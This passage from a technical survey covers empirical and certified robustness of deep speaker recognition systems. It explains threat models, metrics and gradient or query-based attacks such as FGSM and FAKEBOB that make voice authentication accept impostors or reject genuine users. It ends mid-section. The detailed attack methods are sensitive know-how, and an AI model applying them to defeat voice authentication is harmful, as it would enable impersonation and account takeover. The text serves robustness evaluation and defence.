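# Empirical and Certified Robustness of Speaker Recognition Under Adversarial Attack

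## How speaker recognition works and what a robustness figure claims

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people by their voices. Personal virtual assistants and secure access systems use it. Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, date the research back to at least the 1960s. Today's systems are deep neural networks that perform two main tasks. In speaker identification, the system decides which of $K$ enrolled speakers produced a recording. In speaker verification, the system decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be.

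As with image classifiers, someone who knows one of these networks can compute a faint signal that changes its decision when added to a recording. Researchers report resistance to such signals either as the percentage of recordings the system still classified correctly under certain attacks, or as the percentage for which a proof shows that no attack up to a given size can change the decision. Both percentages concern the system's decision, which it reaches through a fairly long chain of computation.

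### From waveform to decision

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) by default uses three-second clips at 16,000 samples per second, so each recording $x$ is a vector of 48,000 samples. The paper scales each sample to lie between −1 and 1.

The front end converts this vector into a representation of how the sound's frequency content changes over time. Usually it cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy in each of a few dozen frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames. Some systems learn the frequency bands instead. The speaker model in the Pyannote toolkit takes the raw waveform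 and applies SincNet, a first layer of band-pass filters whose cut-off frequencies are learned in training. In both designs the front end is part of the model, and an attacker who changes the waveform changes the input to every later stage.

An encoder network then processes the frames, and a pooling step collapses the time axis. Two families of encoder appear most often in the literature on attacks. The older is the x-vector, which *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) builds from a time delay neural network, which applies the same filters at every point in time. The network's first five layers work frame by frame, and each output depends on at most 15 neighbouring frames. The last of these layers has 1,500 channels. Pooling takes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the whole recording, which gives 3,000 numbers regardless of the recording's length. A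 further layer reduces them to a vector of 512 numbers, called the embedding.

ECAPA-TDNN, the other family, keeps this plan and changes most of the parts. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, added blocks that average each channel over the entire recording and use the averages to rescale the channels, so that even the early layers depend on more than a few neighbouring frames. They also fed the outputs of several layers into the pooling step, where the x-vector uses only the last. The pooling itself became a weighted one. If $h_{t,c}$ is the value of channel $c$ at frame $t$, the network computes weights $\alpha_{t,c}$ that sum to 1 over time, and then

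$$\mu_c=\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2-\mu_c^2}.$$

If every weight equals $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of frames, these are the plain mean and standard deviation used in the x-vector. Each channel has its own weights, so one channel can draw on vowels, for example, and another on consonants. The final embedding has 192 numbers.

ECAPA-TDNN is no longer the newest design. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) acknowledges later improvements but still uses ECAPA-TDNN because a public toolkit makes the model easy to obtain and the results easy to reproduce. *ReDimNet2+* (2026) belongs to one of the newer model families.

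Training these networks involves a small detour. Developers train them to classify a fixed set of speakers (5,994 of them for ECAPA-TDNN), then throw away the classifying layer and keep the embedding. The hope is that recordings of one person will land close together even if that person was never in the training data. Adding a new user therefore needs no retraining. The system computes embeddings for a few reference recordings, averages them and rescales the result to length 1. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, itself scaled to length 1, and $M$ reference recordings $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of speaker $k$, the enrolment vector is

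$$c_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x_j)}{\left\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{M} f(x_j)\right\rVert_2}.$$

Other papers call it a centroid or prototype. Korzh and colleagues use five reference recordings per speaker by default.

What remains is to compare the new embedding with the enrolment vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is just the inner product $\langle f(x),c_k\rangle$. (The x-vector system originally used a separately trained statistical classifier, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, for this step.) Identification picks the closest enrolment vector:

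$$F(x)=\arg\min_{k}\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert_2=\arg\max_{k}\,\langle f(x),c_k\rangle .$$

The two versions agree because $\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert_2^2=2-2\langle f(x),c_k\rangle$ when both vectors have length 1. Verification uses only the claimed speaker's enrolment vector and accepts if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$.

Bai and Zhang treat verification as identification with one enrolled speaker ($K=1$), where the person speaking may be someone else. The two tasks can use the same network, but the attacker's problem differs. In identification, a perturbation must push the embedding closer to some wrong enrolment vector than to the right one, while in verification it must push a single score across a fixed threshold. The certificate of Korzh and colleagues uses the two nearest enrolment vectors, so it does not apply to verification, which has only one.

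### Equal error rate

Verification can go wrong in two ways, and the threshold trades one against the other. *VoxSRC 2019* (2019), the report on a public speaker recognition challenge, defines them for a pair of recordings with similarity score $s$:

$$P_{\mathrm{FR}}(\theta)=P(s<\theta\mid\text{same speaker}),\qquad P_{\mathrm{FA}}(\theta)=P(s>\theta\mid\text{different speakers}).$$

Raising the threshold increases false rejections and reduces false acceptances. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A perfect system has an EER of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

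Even without an attacker, the EER depends on both the model and the test set. On the original test list of VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews and other speech from YouTube, Desplanques and colleagues measured 0.87% for ECAPA-TDNN, against 1.26% for the better of two x-vector networks. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) reports 0.91% for the same architecture on the easiest VoxCeleb1 list it uses, and 6.50% on VOiCES, a set of recordings made at a distance in noisy rooms. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) reports 29.78% on clips shorter than one second.

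*Layer-aware TDNN* (2024) points out that the metric is also slightly unfair, because the evaluator chooses the threshold from the test scores. A working system has to fix its threshold beforehand, and its two error rates may then differ. This matters a good deal for an attack on verification, since the attacker has to get a score across that threshold.

A low EER does not guarantee good identification either. Korzh and colleagues report an EER of 0.34% for their ECAPA-TDNN, yet the same network identified the right speaker for only 95.0% of recordings. They enroll 1,118 speakers by default, so each recording has 1,117 wrong candidates. If 0.34% of those comparisons clear the threshold, each recording has about four false matches on average, and identification succeeds only when the true speaker outscores all of them.

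### The size of a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a signal $\delta$, of the same length as the recording, that someone computes in order to change the model's decision on $x+\delta$. With no limit on its size the exercise would be pointless, because the attacker could simply replace one voice with another. So the evaluator sets a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and admits only those $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$, in one of two common norms:

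$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of its total energy over the recording, while the L-infinity norm is the size of its largest sample. Shifting every sample of a three-second clip at 16 kHz by 0.001 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of $0.001\times\sqrt{48{,}000}\approx0.22$. A one-sample click of height 0.22 has the same L2 norm, but its L-infinity norm is about 220 times as large. A budget of 0.01 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm it uses.

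### Three accuracies and their order

Take a test set of $m$ recordings $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and fix a model, a norm and a budget. The quantity everybody would like to know is the true robust accuracy:

$$A_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\bigl\{i : F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

A single failure anywhere within the budget disqualifies a recording, so the definition amounts to correctness under the worst perturbation. Since $\delta=0$ is within the budget, a recording that the model gets wrong without any perturbation also counts as a failure. This is stricter than local robustness, which *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines as a decision that stays the same throughout the budget. A model that assigns a recording to the same wrong speaker throughout the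 budget satisfies that definition. For verification, $y_i$ is the correct choice between accepting and rejecting, and the rest of the definition is unchanged.

Nobody can try every $\delta$ in a space of 48,000 dimensions. Exact algorithms exist for some kinds of network, but the problem they solve is NP-complete (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*), and they take too long to run on networks of ordinary size. In practice, there are two substitutes for exact algorithms.

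Empirical robust accuracy, $A_{\text{emp}}$, is the share of recordings that the model still recognises correctly under the attacks tested, usually gradient-based ones. Certified accuracy, $A_{\text{cert}}$, is the share that the model recognises correctly with a certified radius $R(x_i)$ greater than $\varepsilon$. The certified radius is the perturbation size below which a proof shows that the decision on that recording cannot change. For speaker identification, the proof comes from randomized smoothing, which averages the network's output over many noisy copies of the recording.

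The three quantities stand in a fixed order, and two short steps establish it.

A recording counts towards the certified accuracy only if the model's answer is correct and is proven to stay correct under every perturbation within the budget. Every certified recording is therefore robust, but a robust recording may go uncertified because the proof method is too loose. Hence $A_{\text{cert}}\le A_{\text{true}}$.

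Now suppose that a recording is truly robust. The model gets it right under every perturbation within the budget, and the attacks that somebody ran produced only a few of those, so the recording survives them. Again the converse can fail, because the damaging perturbation may be one that nobody found. Hence $A_{\text{true}}\le A_{\text{emp}}$, and altogether

$$A_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;A_{\text{true}}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;A_{\text{emp}}(\varepsilon).$$

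The left-hand inequality may not hold for randomized smoothing. The method estimates its averages from random samples, so it can certify a recording that is not robust, with a small probability that the evaluator chooses in advance.

Attacks and certificates are each conclusive in only one direction. One harmful perturbation shows that a recording is vulnerable, but a thousand harmless ones leave the question open because, as *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes, a more effective or unseen attack may still succeed. A certificate settles that the recording is robust, but failure to issue one can mean either that the recording is vulnerable or that the method was too weak, as Li and colleagues note.

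*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 published image classifiers with a stronger set of attacks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%. The models themselves had not changed, which is why Mangal and colleagues describe empirical robust accuracy as depending on when it is assessed as well as on the attacks used.

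In an invented example, 30 of 100 recordings receive a certificate at the chosen budget, 45 fail (an attack breaks them, or the model already had them wrong), and the other 25 are undecided because they have no certificate but withstand the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is 30%, and empirical robust accuracy is $30+25=55\%$. True robust accuracy lies somewhere from 30% to 55%, and nothing in the data favours the middle of that range. A better attack that breaks ten of the undecided recordings would lower the upper end to 45%, and a tighter proof that certifies ten of them would raise the lower end to 40%.

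No recording should be both certified and broken at the same budget. If one is, either there is a bug or random sampling error produced a false certificate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) makes a similar check on image classifiers by comparing totals, and finds the empirical figure above the certified one at every budget. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, since an ineffective attack would also produce it.

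Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket the true robust accuracy only if both refer to the same model and the same set of perturbations. Randomized smoothing certifies the smoothed model, so its certified accuracy should be compared with attacks on that model; the original network may do better or worse. The norms can also differ. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks with an L-infinity budget to certificates at the same number in L2, and warns that the comparison is only a consistency check. On a three-second clip, an L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 2.19, so an attack within that budget could succeed on a recording with an L2 certificate at 0.01 without contradicting the certificate.

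The same study also calculates certified accuracy over all samples but empirical robustness over only those classified correctly before any attack. In the example of 100 recordings, suppose that the model misclassified 5 of the 45 failures even before the attack. The empirical figure then becomes 55 out of 95, or 57.9%. This raises the upper end of the range by almost three points, even though the model and the attack are the same.

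## Choosing the attacker, the metric and the perturbation size

Before attacking a speaker recognition system, evaluators have to decide what the attacker can see of it, which error the attacker wants, how to count that error, and how large the perturbation may be. Two evaluators who decide differently can publish quite different robustness figures for the same network and recordings. These choices are mostly straightforward for identification but harder for verification, largely because of its threshold.

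### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how the score changes with each sample of the recording. A query-only attacker submits recordings and uses the system's replies, which include a score in some systems and only a decision in others. An attacker who cannot make enough queries relies on transfer, computing the perturbation against a substitute model and hoping that it also works on the real one.

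Real attackers rarely have white-box access. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) acknowledges this but treats white-box results as an upper bound on how effective attacks can be. The best possible white-box attack does provide such a bound, but a badly tuned one can do worse than a good query attack. An evaluator who wants to compare the result with a certificate should still assume white-box access, because true robust accuracy accounts for every perturbation within the budget, whether or not an attacker could find it through queries.

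Scores can be easy for an attacker to obtain. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that cloud services often return a score so that customers can set their own acceptance policy, and that the network traffic may contain it even when the screen shows only the decision. If verification runs on a phone, someone who controls the phone can read the score from memory.

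Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, showed how far scores alone can take an attacker. Their attack, FAKEBOB, replaces the gradient with an estimate. Starting from the current recording $x$, the attacker makes $m=50$ noisy copies $x+\sigma u_j$, where the $u_j$ are Gaussian noise in pairs of opposite sign and $\sigma=0.001$, submits them all, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j,\qquad f(x)=\max\{\theta-S(x),\,-\kappa\}.$$

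Here $S(x)$ is the score, $\theta$ the threshold and $\kappa$ the margin by which the attacker wants the score to exceed it. Moving every sample a small step against the sign of $\hat g$ should raise the score. The attacker then clips the result so that no sample differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, and repeats.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold $\theta$ either. Chen and colleagues estimated it by raising the score of a rejected recording in small steps until the system accepted it, then using the score at that point as the estimate. On one system, the estimate was 1.47 and the true threshold was 1.45.

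With $\varepsilon=0.002$, the attack succeeded in 99% of attempts against verification by an i-vector system (a statistical predecessor of the x-vector), taking 84 iterations, or 4,200 queries, on average. It succeeded in 100% of attempts against an x-vector system, with an average of 92 iterations, or 4,600 queries. It also always succeeded against Talentedsoft, a commercial system, after about 2,500 queries on average. These tests were small, with five enrolled speakers for each system. Microsoft Azure returned a decision and a rough confidence level but no score, so Chen and colleagues had to rely on transfer. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, 25 times the earlier budget, Azure's identification service matched 26% of the recordings to the intended speaker.

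### Which error the attacker wants

In identification, a targeted attacker wants the system to name one particular speaker, while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack is easier. Against x-vector identification, FAKEBOB needed an average of 117 iterations for a targeted attack and 73 for an untargeted one. True robust accuracy counts any wrong answer as a failure, so running only targeted attacks still gives a valid upper bound on it, but usually a looser one than untargeted attacks would give.

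A verification trial pairs a test recording with a claimed identity. It is a target trial if the claim is true and a non-target trial if it is false. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector Based Speaker Verification Systems*, leave the enrolment recording alone and perturb the test recording:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} k\,S(x+\delta),\qquad k=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{for a non-target trial,}\\ -1 & \text{for a target trial.}\end{cases}$$

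The attacker either raises an impostor's score until the system accepts (impersonation, $k=+1$) or lowers a genuine speaker's score until the system rejects (evasion, $k=-1$). Terminology varies; for example, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) calls impersonation the targeted attack.

The two errors benefit different people, and *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists the goals behind each. An attacker can use impersonation to unlock a victim's phone or authorise a payment. Evasion can shut a user out of their own account, but it can also help a suspect avoid detection or an ordinary person escape excessive surveillance.

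Evasion is also much easier by accident. Li and colleagues give more weight to false acceptances because random noise can stop a system from recognising its owner. A high false rejection rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also tests random noise of the same size.

In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) attacked a speech-to-text model, not the speaker model. They computed perturbations that made it transcribe a chosen phrase, then checked whether ECAPA-TDNN still matched the speaker, at a threshold that let through 0.1% of impostors. ECAPA-TDNN matched all 109 speakers when the phrase was "yes", but only 44% for one long sentence. They attribute much of this drop to the sounds in the phrase, but the perturbations also grew louder as verification got worse, and the experiment doesn't separate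 the two effects.

An evaluation of verification should report impersonation and evasion separately, because a single average over both kinds of trial would depend on how many of each the test list contains.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

An operator sets the verification threshold before any attack, and the evaluator should do the same. *Voting for the right answer* (2021) splits its trials into two parts, chooses the threshold on one, and reports false acceptances and false rejections on the other. For a robustness test, the evaluator should choose the threshold on clean trials.

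Many papers instead recompute the equal error rate (EER) on the attacked trials. An invented example shows the problem. Five target trials have clean scores of 0.82, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45, and five non-target trials have 0.50, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.11. A threshold of 0.48 rejects one target trial and accepts one non-target trial, so the EER is 20%. An attack then leaves the target scores unchanged and adds 0.30 to every non-target score, which gives 0.80, 0.65, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.41.

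| Trials | Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.48 | 20% | 20% |
| Attacked, same threshold | 0.48 | 80% | 20% |
| Attacked, EER recomputed | 0.62 | 40% | 40% |

The deployed system accepts four out of five impostors. Recomputing the EER on the attacked scores raises the threshold to about 0.62 and halves the reported false acceptance rate to 40%, but the deployed system does not use that threshold. To choose it, the operator would have needed the attacked scores in advance and would have had to reject two out of five genuine speakers instead of one, even when there was no attack.

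The EER can also overstate how often an attack gets impostors accepted. Li and colleagues attacked an i-vector system with a clean EER of 7.20%. At one of their larger perturbation sizes, the system accepted 18.14% of impostors, but the EER was 50.25%. They attribute this to the perturbation being so large that it acted as mere noise. Noise seldom gets impostors accepted, but it does get genuine speakers rejected, and the EER combines the two effects. At a smaller size, where the attack worked as intended, the system accepted 96.87% of impostors and the EER was 97.64%.

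An EER can exceed 50%. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) reports a rise from 2.88% to over 70%, and explains that this happens because the attacker pushes impostors' scores above a fixed threshold and genuine speakers' scores below it. The EER doesn't measure how many impostors the original threshold would have let in, which the system's operator needs to know.

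Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning*, admit that their earlier paper "simply and crudely" used the EER, and define separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for attacked trials. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) keeps the EER for genuine speech and measures security by the false acceptance rate under attack. *LMD* (2022) reports the minimum detection cost alongside the attack success rate. This cost has the same weakness as a recomputed EER because it is calculated at the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two errors, weighted by assumed costs.

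A free threshold makes sense in one setting, the competition described in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024). Contestants use speaker verification to re-identify people whose voices another system has disguised. The recogniser is the attacker's own tool, so they can set it however they like, and a lower EER means a stronger attacker.

Papers should report the decision threshold even when it is fixed. Chen and colleagues chose theirs so that the i-vector system accepted about 10% of ordinary impostors, which is lax for a security product. When they moved it to the clean EER point of 2.2%, FAKEBOB still succeeded 99% of the time but needed an average of 120 iterations instead of 84.

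### Converting between norms and signal-to-noise ratio

Papers state the perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm, in the L2 norm, or as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation in decibels. Converting between them takes two facts about the recording: its number of samples $n$, and its root-mean-square amplitude $r$, which measures its loudness. If no sample of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

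$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt n,\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\;\ge\;20\log_{10}\frac{r}{\varepsilon}.$$

Equality holds when every sample moves by the full $\varepsilon$. For a three-second clip at 16 kHz, $\sqrt n\approx219$. With samples scaled from −1 to 1, $r=0.05$ is a plausible value for speech, which gives the recording an L2 norm of about 11. The last column of the table gives the average SNR that Chen and colleagues measured for FAKEBOB against i-vector identification.

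| L-infinity budget | Largest L2 norm | Lowest SNR | SNR measured for FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 54 dB | |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 34 dB | 36.4 dB |
| 0.002 | 0.44 | 28 dB | 30.2 dB |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 14 dB | 16.2 dB |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0 dB | 12.0 dB |

The measured SNR is about 2 dB above the calculated minimum in every row except the last, where it is 12 dB above. In that row the attack took only 18 iterations on average, in steps of at most 0.001, so it typically ended long before any sample could have moved by 0.05. Because an attack may use much less than its stated budget, the measured SNR is worth reporting too.

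The conversion between an L-infinity budget and SNR depends on the recording's level. At the same budget, a recording with half the amplitude has an SNR 6 dB lower. Clip length does not affect this conversion, but it does affect how much an L2 budget lets each sample change. An L2 budget of 0.22 allows an average change of 0.001 per sample over three seconds, but only about 0.0003 over thirty. An L2 budget is therefore incomplete without a clip length, and so are certified radii for speaker identification, which are usually stated in L2.

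Decibels can also mislead when converted to percentages. Chen and colleagues describe an SNR of 31.5 dB as a perturbation of less than 0.071%, which is the ratio of the perturbation's power to the speech's power. The amplitude ratio is about 2.7%.

Some budgets can't be converted to a waveform budget, so the two can't be compared on the same axis. Li and colleagues use values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 50, and Wu and colleagues use 0.3 and 0.6, but both perturb the acoustic features that the front end computes rather than the waveform. A change of 1 in a log-spectrum value corresponds to a much larger change in the waveform where the speech is loud than where it is quiet. These experiments still show that the models are fragile.

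### What the norms leave out about hearing

Researchers bound the perturbation partly to keep people from noticing the attack, since larger perturbations are generally easier to hear. Chen and colleagues asked online participants whether recordings sounded clean or noisy. Participants heard noise in 10.7% of cases for untouched recordings, 20.2% for perturbations with $\varepsilon=0.002$, and 84.8% for those with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is large enough for the attack to still work when played through a loudspeaker.

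Participants also judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker, and 54.6% said yes when one of the two was adversarial, against 53.7% when both were clean. This test could hardly have picked up a subtle change of voice, since barely half of the answers were right even for clean pairs. Li and colleagues ran a more sensitive test, in which eight listeners heard an original recording, its adversarial version and a repeat of one of them, and had to say which one had been repeated. They were right 51.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. At the same perturbation size, the system accepted 99.99% of impostors.

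The norms don't measure where in time and frequency the perturbation falls. Loud speech masks fainter sounds at nearby frequencies, and Wu and colleagues cite an attack that uses this masking to make its perturbation harder to hear. The same energy in a pause between words would be much more noticeable.

A perturbation can have a large norm and still be inaudible. A recording delayed by a fraction of a second sounds the same, but if the delayed copy and the original are roughly uncorrelated, their difference has an L2 norm of about $\sqrt2\times11\approx15.5$, or an SNR of −3 dB. By that measure, the delay is a larger perturbation than anything in the table. A norm budget is best treated as a precise, reproducible limit that keeps the perturbation quiet when the budget is small enough, rather than as a model of hearing.

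### An attacker who already has the enrolment recording

A white-box attacker on verification needs the claimed speaker's enrolment vector to compute $S(x+\delta)$ and its gradient, and in most experiments this vector comes from the enrolment recording itself. Wu and colleagues explicitly state that the adversary knows the enrolment utterance. *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System* (Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption self-defeating because in text-independent verification, where the user may say anything, an attacker who has the recording can play it to the system without a perturbation.

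This criticism of the usual impersonation scenario seems right, but it has limits. Hwang and colleagues note that many systems store only the enrolment vector, so a thief could steal the vector without getting a recording. FAKEBOB needs neither the vector nor a recording if it can query the system for scores. The objection doesn't apply to evasion, because playing the enrolment recording would only help the system recognise the speaker. Sankala and colleagues accept that the tests give insight into how the models work and how small perturbations affect them. A 90% false acceptance rate from such a test measures how easily the model's decisions flip, not the probability of a break-in.

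Their alternative is to attack text-dependent verification, where the right person must say the right password. The attacker has ordinary speech from the victim but no recording of the victim saying the password. Writing $w_1,\dots,w_M$ for the victim's other recordings and $s$ for the recording to disguise, the attacker minimises

$$L(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\{\theta-S(w_i,\,s+\delta),\,-\kappa\}$$

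subject to an L-infinity budget, where $S(w_i,s+\delta)$ is the score for the pair. The idea is that a signal which matches the victim saying many different phrases may also match the victim saying the password.

The experiment used 62 speakers and ten passwords, with the system's threshold held fixed. When $s$ was the victim saying the wrong phrase, the system accepted 64.28% of comparisons, at an average SNR of 30.30 dB. The acceptance rate was 60.52% for an impostor saying the correct password and 42.12% for an impostor saying the wrong one. Without the attack, the system performed well, with an average EER of 0.95%. The attack removes one unrealistic assumption but still requires white-box access, which is also unrealistic.

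### Attacks that no small norm ball contains

Plenty of attacks on speaker recognition fall outside any norm ball (the set of all perturbations within a budget) small enough to be useful.

FAKEBOB is a borderline case. Its direct version stays within an L-infinity budget of 0.002 and differs from a white-box attack only in the attacker's access, so a model that is truly robust at that budget would resist it. The transfer version uses a much larger budget. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the perturbation may be as strong as the speech, and the measured SNR for the attack on Azure was 6.8 dB.

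Malacopula, an attack by Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, has no size limit. It starts from speech that is already fake, produced by speech synthesis or voice conversion, and passes it through a filter that makes it resemble the victim more closely:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K} x^{k} * (w\odot c_k).$$

Each branch raises the samples to the power $k$ and convolves the result with a short filter $c_k$, tapered by a fixed window $w$. The attacker adjusts the $c_k$ to bring the output's embedding close to that of a genuine enrolment recording, then rescales the output to a peak of 1. With five branches of 257 coefficients, the attacker chooses only 1,285 numbers, compared with 48,000 for an additive perturbation of a three-second clip, but those numbers can change every sample by a large amount. The attacker can also reuse the same coefficients for any recording from the same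 synthesiser aimed at the same victim.

The filters made three recent verification systems more vulnerable, including two whose gradients the attacker had not used. The practical size of the effect is hard to judge because Todisco and colleagues report only an EER between genuine and fake speech, which does not use a fixed threshold. The attack also lowered automatic estimates of speech quality from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2, and a standard detector of fake speech caught the filtered recordings more easily than the unfiltered ones in nearly all cases. The objection of Sankala and colleagues applies here too, because the attack needs an enrolment recording.

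Hwang and colleagues' attack doesn't need a source recording. They train a network to turn speaker embeddings back into speech, and use the scores to search among embeddings, a much smaller space than waveforms. Their best variant succeeded up to 91.65% of the time with 50 queries and no recording of the victim. They say FAKEBOB needs 10,000 queries or more. Chen and colleagues report much lower averages for it, but 50 queries is still far fewer. Human mimics do far worse than these attacks. In an early study cited by the survey of threats, they raised the false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

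A certificate against additive perturbations can't cover synthetic speech in general, however large the budget or however good the proof method. Two unrelated three-second recordings at ordinary loudness lie about 15.5 apart in L2, for the same reason that the delayed copy did. If they come from different speakers, no model can be correct throughout a ball of radius 8 around each, because the balls overlap and a recording in the overlap would need two different answers. Systems that have to withstand synthetic speech therefore need a separate detector.

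## Running gradient attacks at increasing strength

Once the evaluator has fixed the attacker, the metric and the budget, the next step is to search for a perturbation within the budget that changes the model's decision. A white-box attacker searches by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's output changes as each sample of the recording changes.

In papers, a "stronger" attack can mean one with a larger perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ or one that searches better within the same budget. A larger budget changes the quantity being measured, because true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as $\varepsilon$ grows. A better search brings the measured accuracy closer to the true robust accuracy, which stays unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because running an attack for more steps can both improve the search and let the perturbation grow.

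### The loss

A gradient attack tries to increase a number called the loss. The error count is unsuitable as the loss because the system's decision stays constant until it flips, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For identification, write $z_k$ for the model's score for speaker $k$ and $y$ for the true speaker. The two usual choices are cross-entropy and a margin:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{k\neq y} z_k-z_y .$$

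Cross-entropy loss rises as the model's probability for the true speaker falls. Developers usually train with this loss, so the code for it already exists. The margin is positive exactly when some wrong speaker scores higher than the true speaker.

The choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss matters when the scores are cosine similarities to enrolment vectors, $z_k=\langle f(x),c_k\rangle$. Cross-entropy then pushes the embedding in the direction $\sum_k p_k c_k-c_y$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of speaker $k$. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, no probability can be more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times another, and with a thousand speakers they are all tiny. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the embedding away from the true speaker and towards the average of all speakers, while the margin loss pushes it towards the nearest wrong speaker, as an attacker wants. Multiplying the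 similarities by a constant such as 30 before applying cross-entropy removes most of the difference.

Verification produces only one score, so the loss is the cosine score $S(x+\delta)$ for an impostor and $-S(x+\delta)$ for a genuine speaker. The threshold does not affect the gradient, and the attacker uses it only to decide when to stop.

### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the full budget:

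$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x,y)\bigr).$$

To see why, write $g$ for the gradient at $x$. For small perturbations

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The best choice is $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. This choice depends only on the sign of $g_i$, because changing one sample doesn't limit how much the others can change. Under an L2 budget it does, so the best choice becomes $\delta=\varepsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which makes larger changes to the samples that affect the loss more.

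If the loss were a linear function of the waveform, the approximation would be exact and no perturbation within the budget could raise the loss more than FGSM does. This holds for a verification score or for two speakers. With more speakers, the cross-entropy gradient mixes the directions towards several rivals even in a linear model, so the attacker should compute one step per rival and keep the best. Suppose a three-second clip has 48,000 samples and a linear score has a gradient of $\pm0.01$ with respect to each. At $\varepsilon=0.002$, FGSM raises the score by $48{,}000\times0.01\times0.002=0.96$. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only $\sqrt{48{,}000}\times0.01\times0.002\approx0.0044$. FGSM's effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{48{,}000}\approx219$, which explains how a perturbation as quiet as harmless noise can still flip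 the decision.

Speaker networks are far from linear, so the gradient that FGSM uses may be accurate only near the starting point. For example, if the loss changes by $4t-t^2$, where $t$ is the distance along the FGSM direction in units of 0.001, the slope at the start is 4 and FGSM moves forward by its full budget. A budget of 0.002 takes it to the peak, where the loss has risen by 4. A budget of 0.005 takes it past the peak, to a point where the loss is 5 lower than for the untouched recording ($20-25=-5$), even though the peak is still within the budget.

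### Many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

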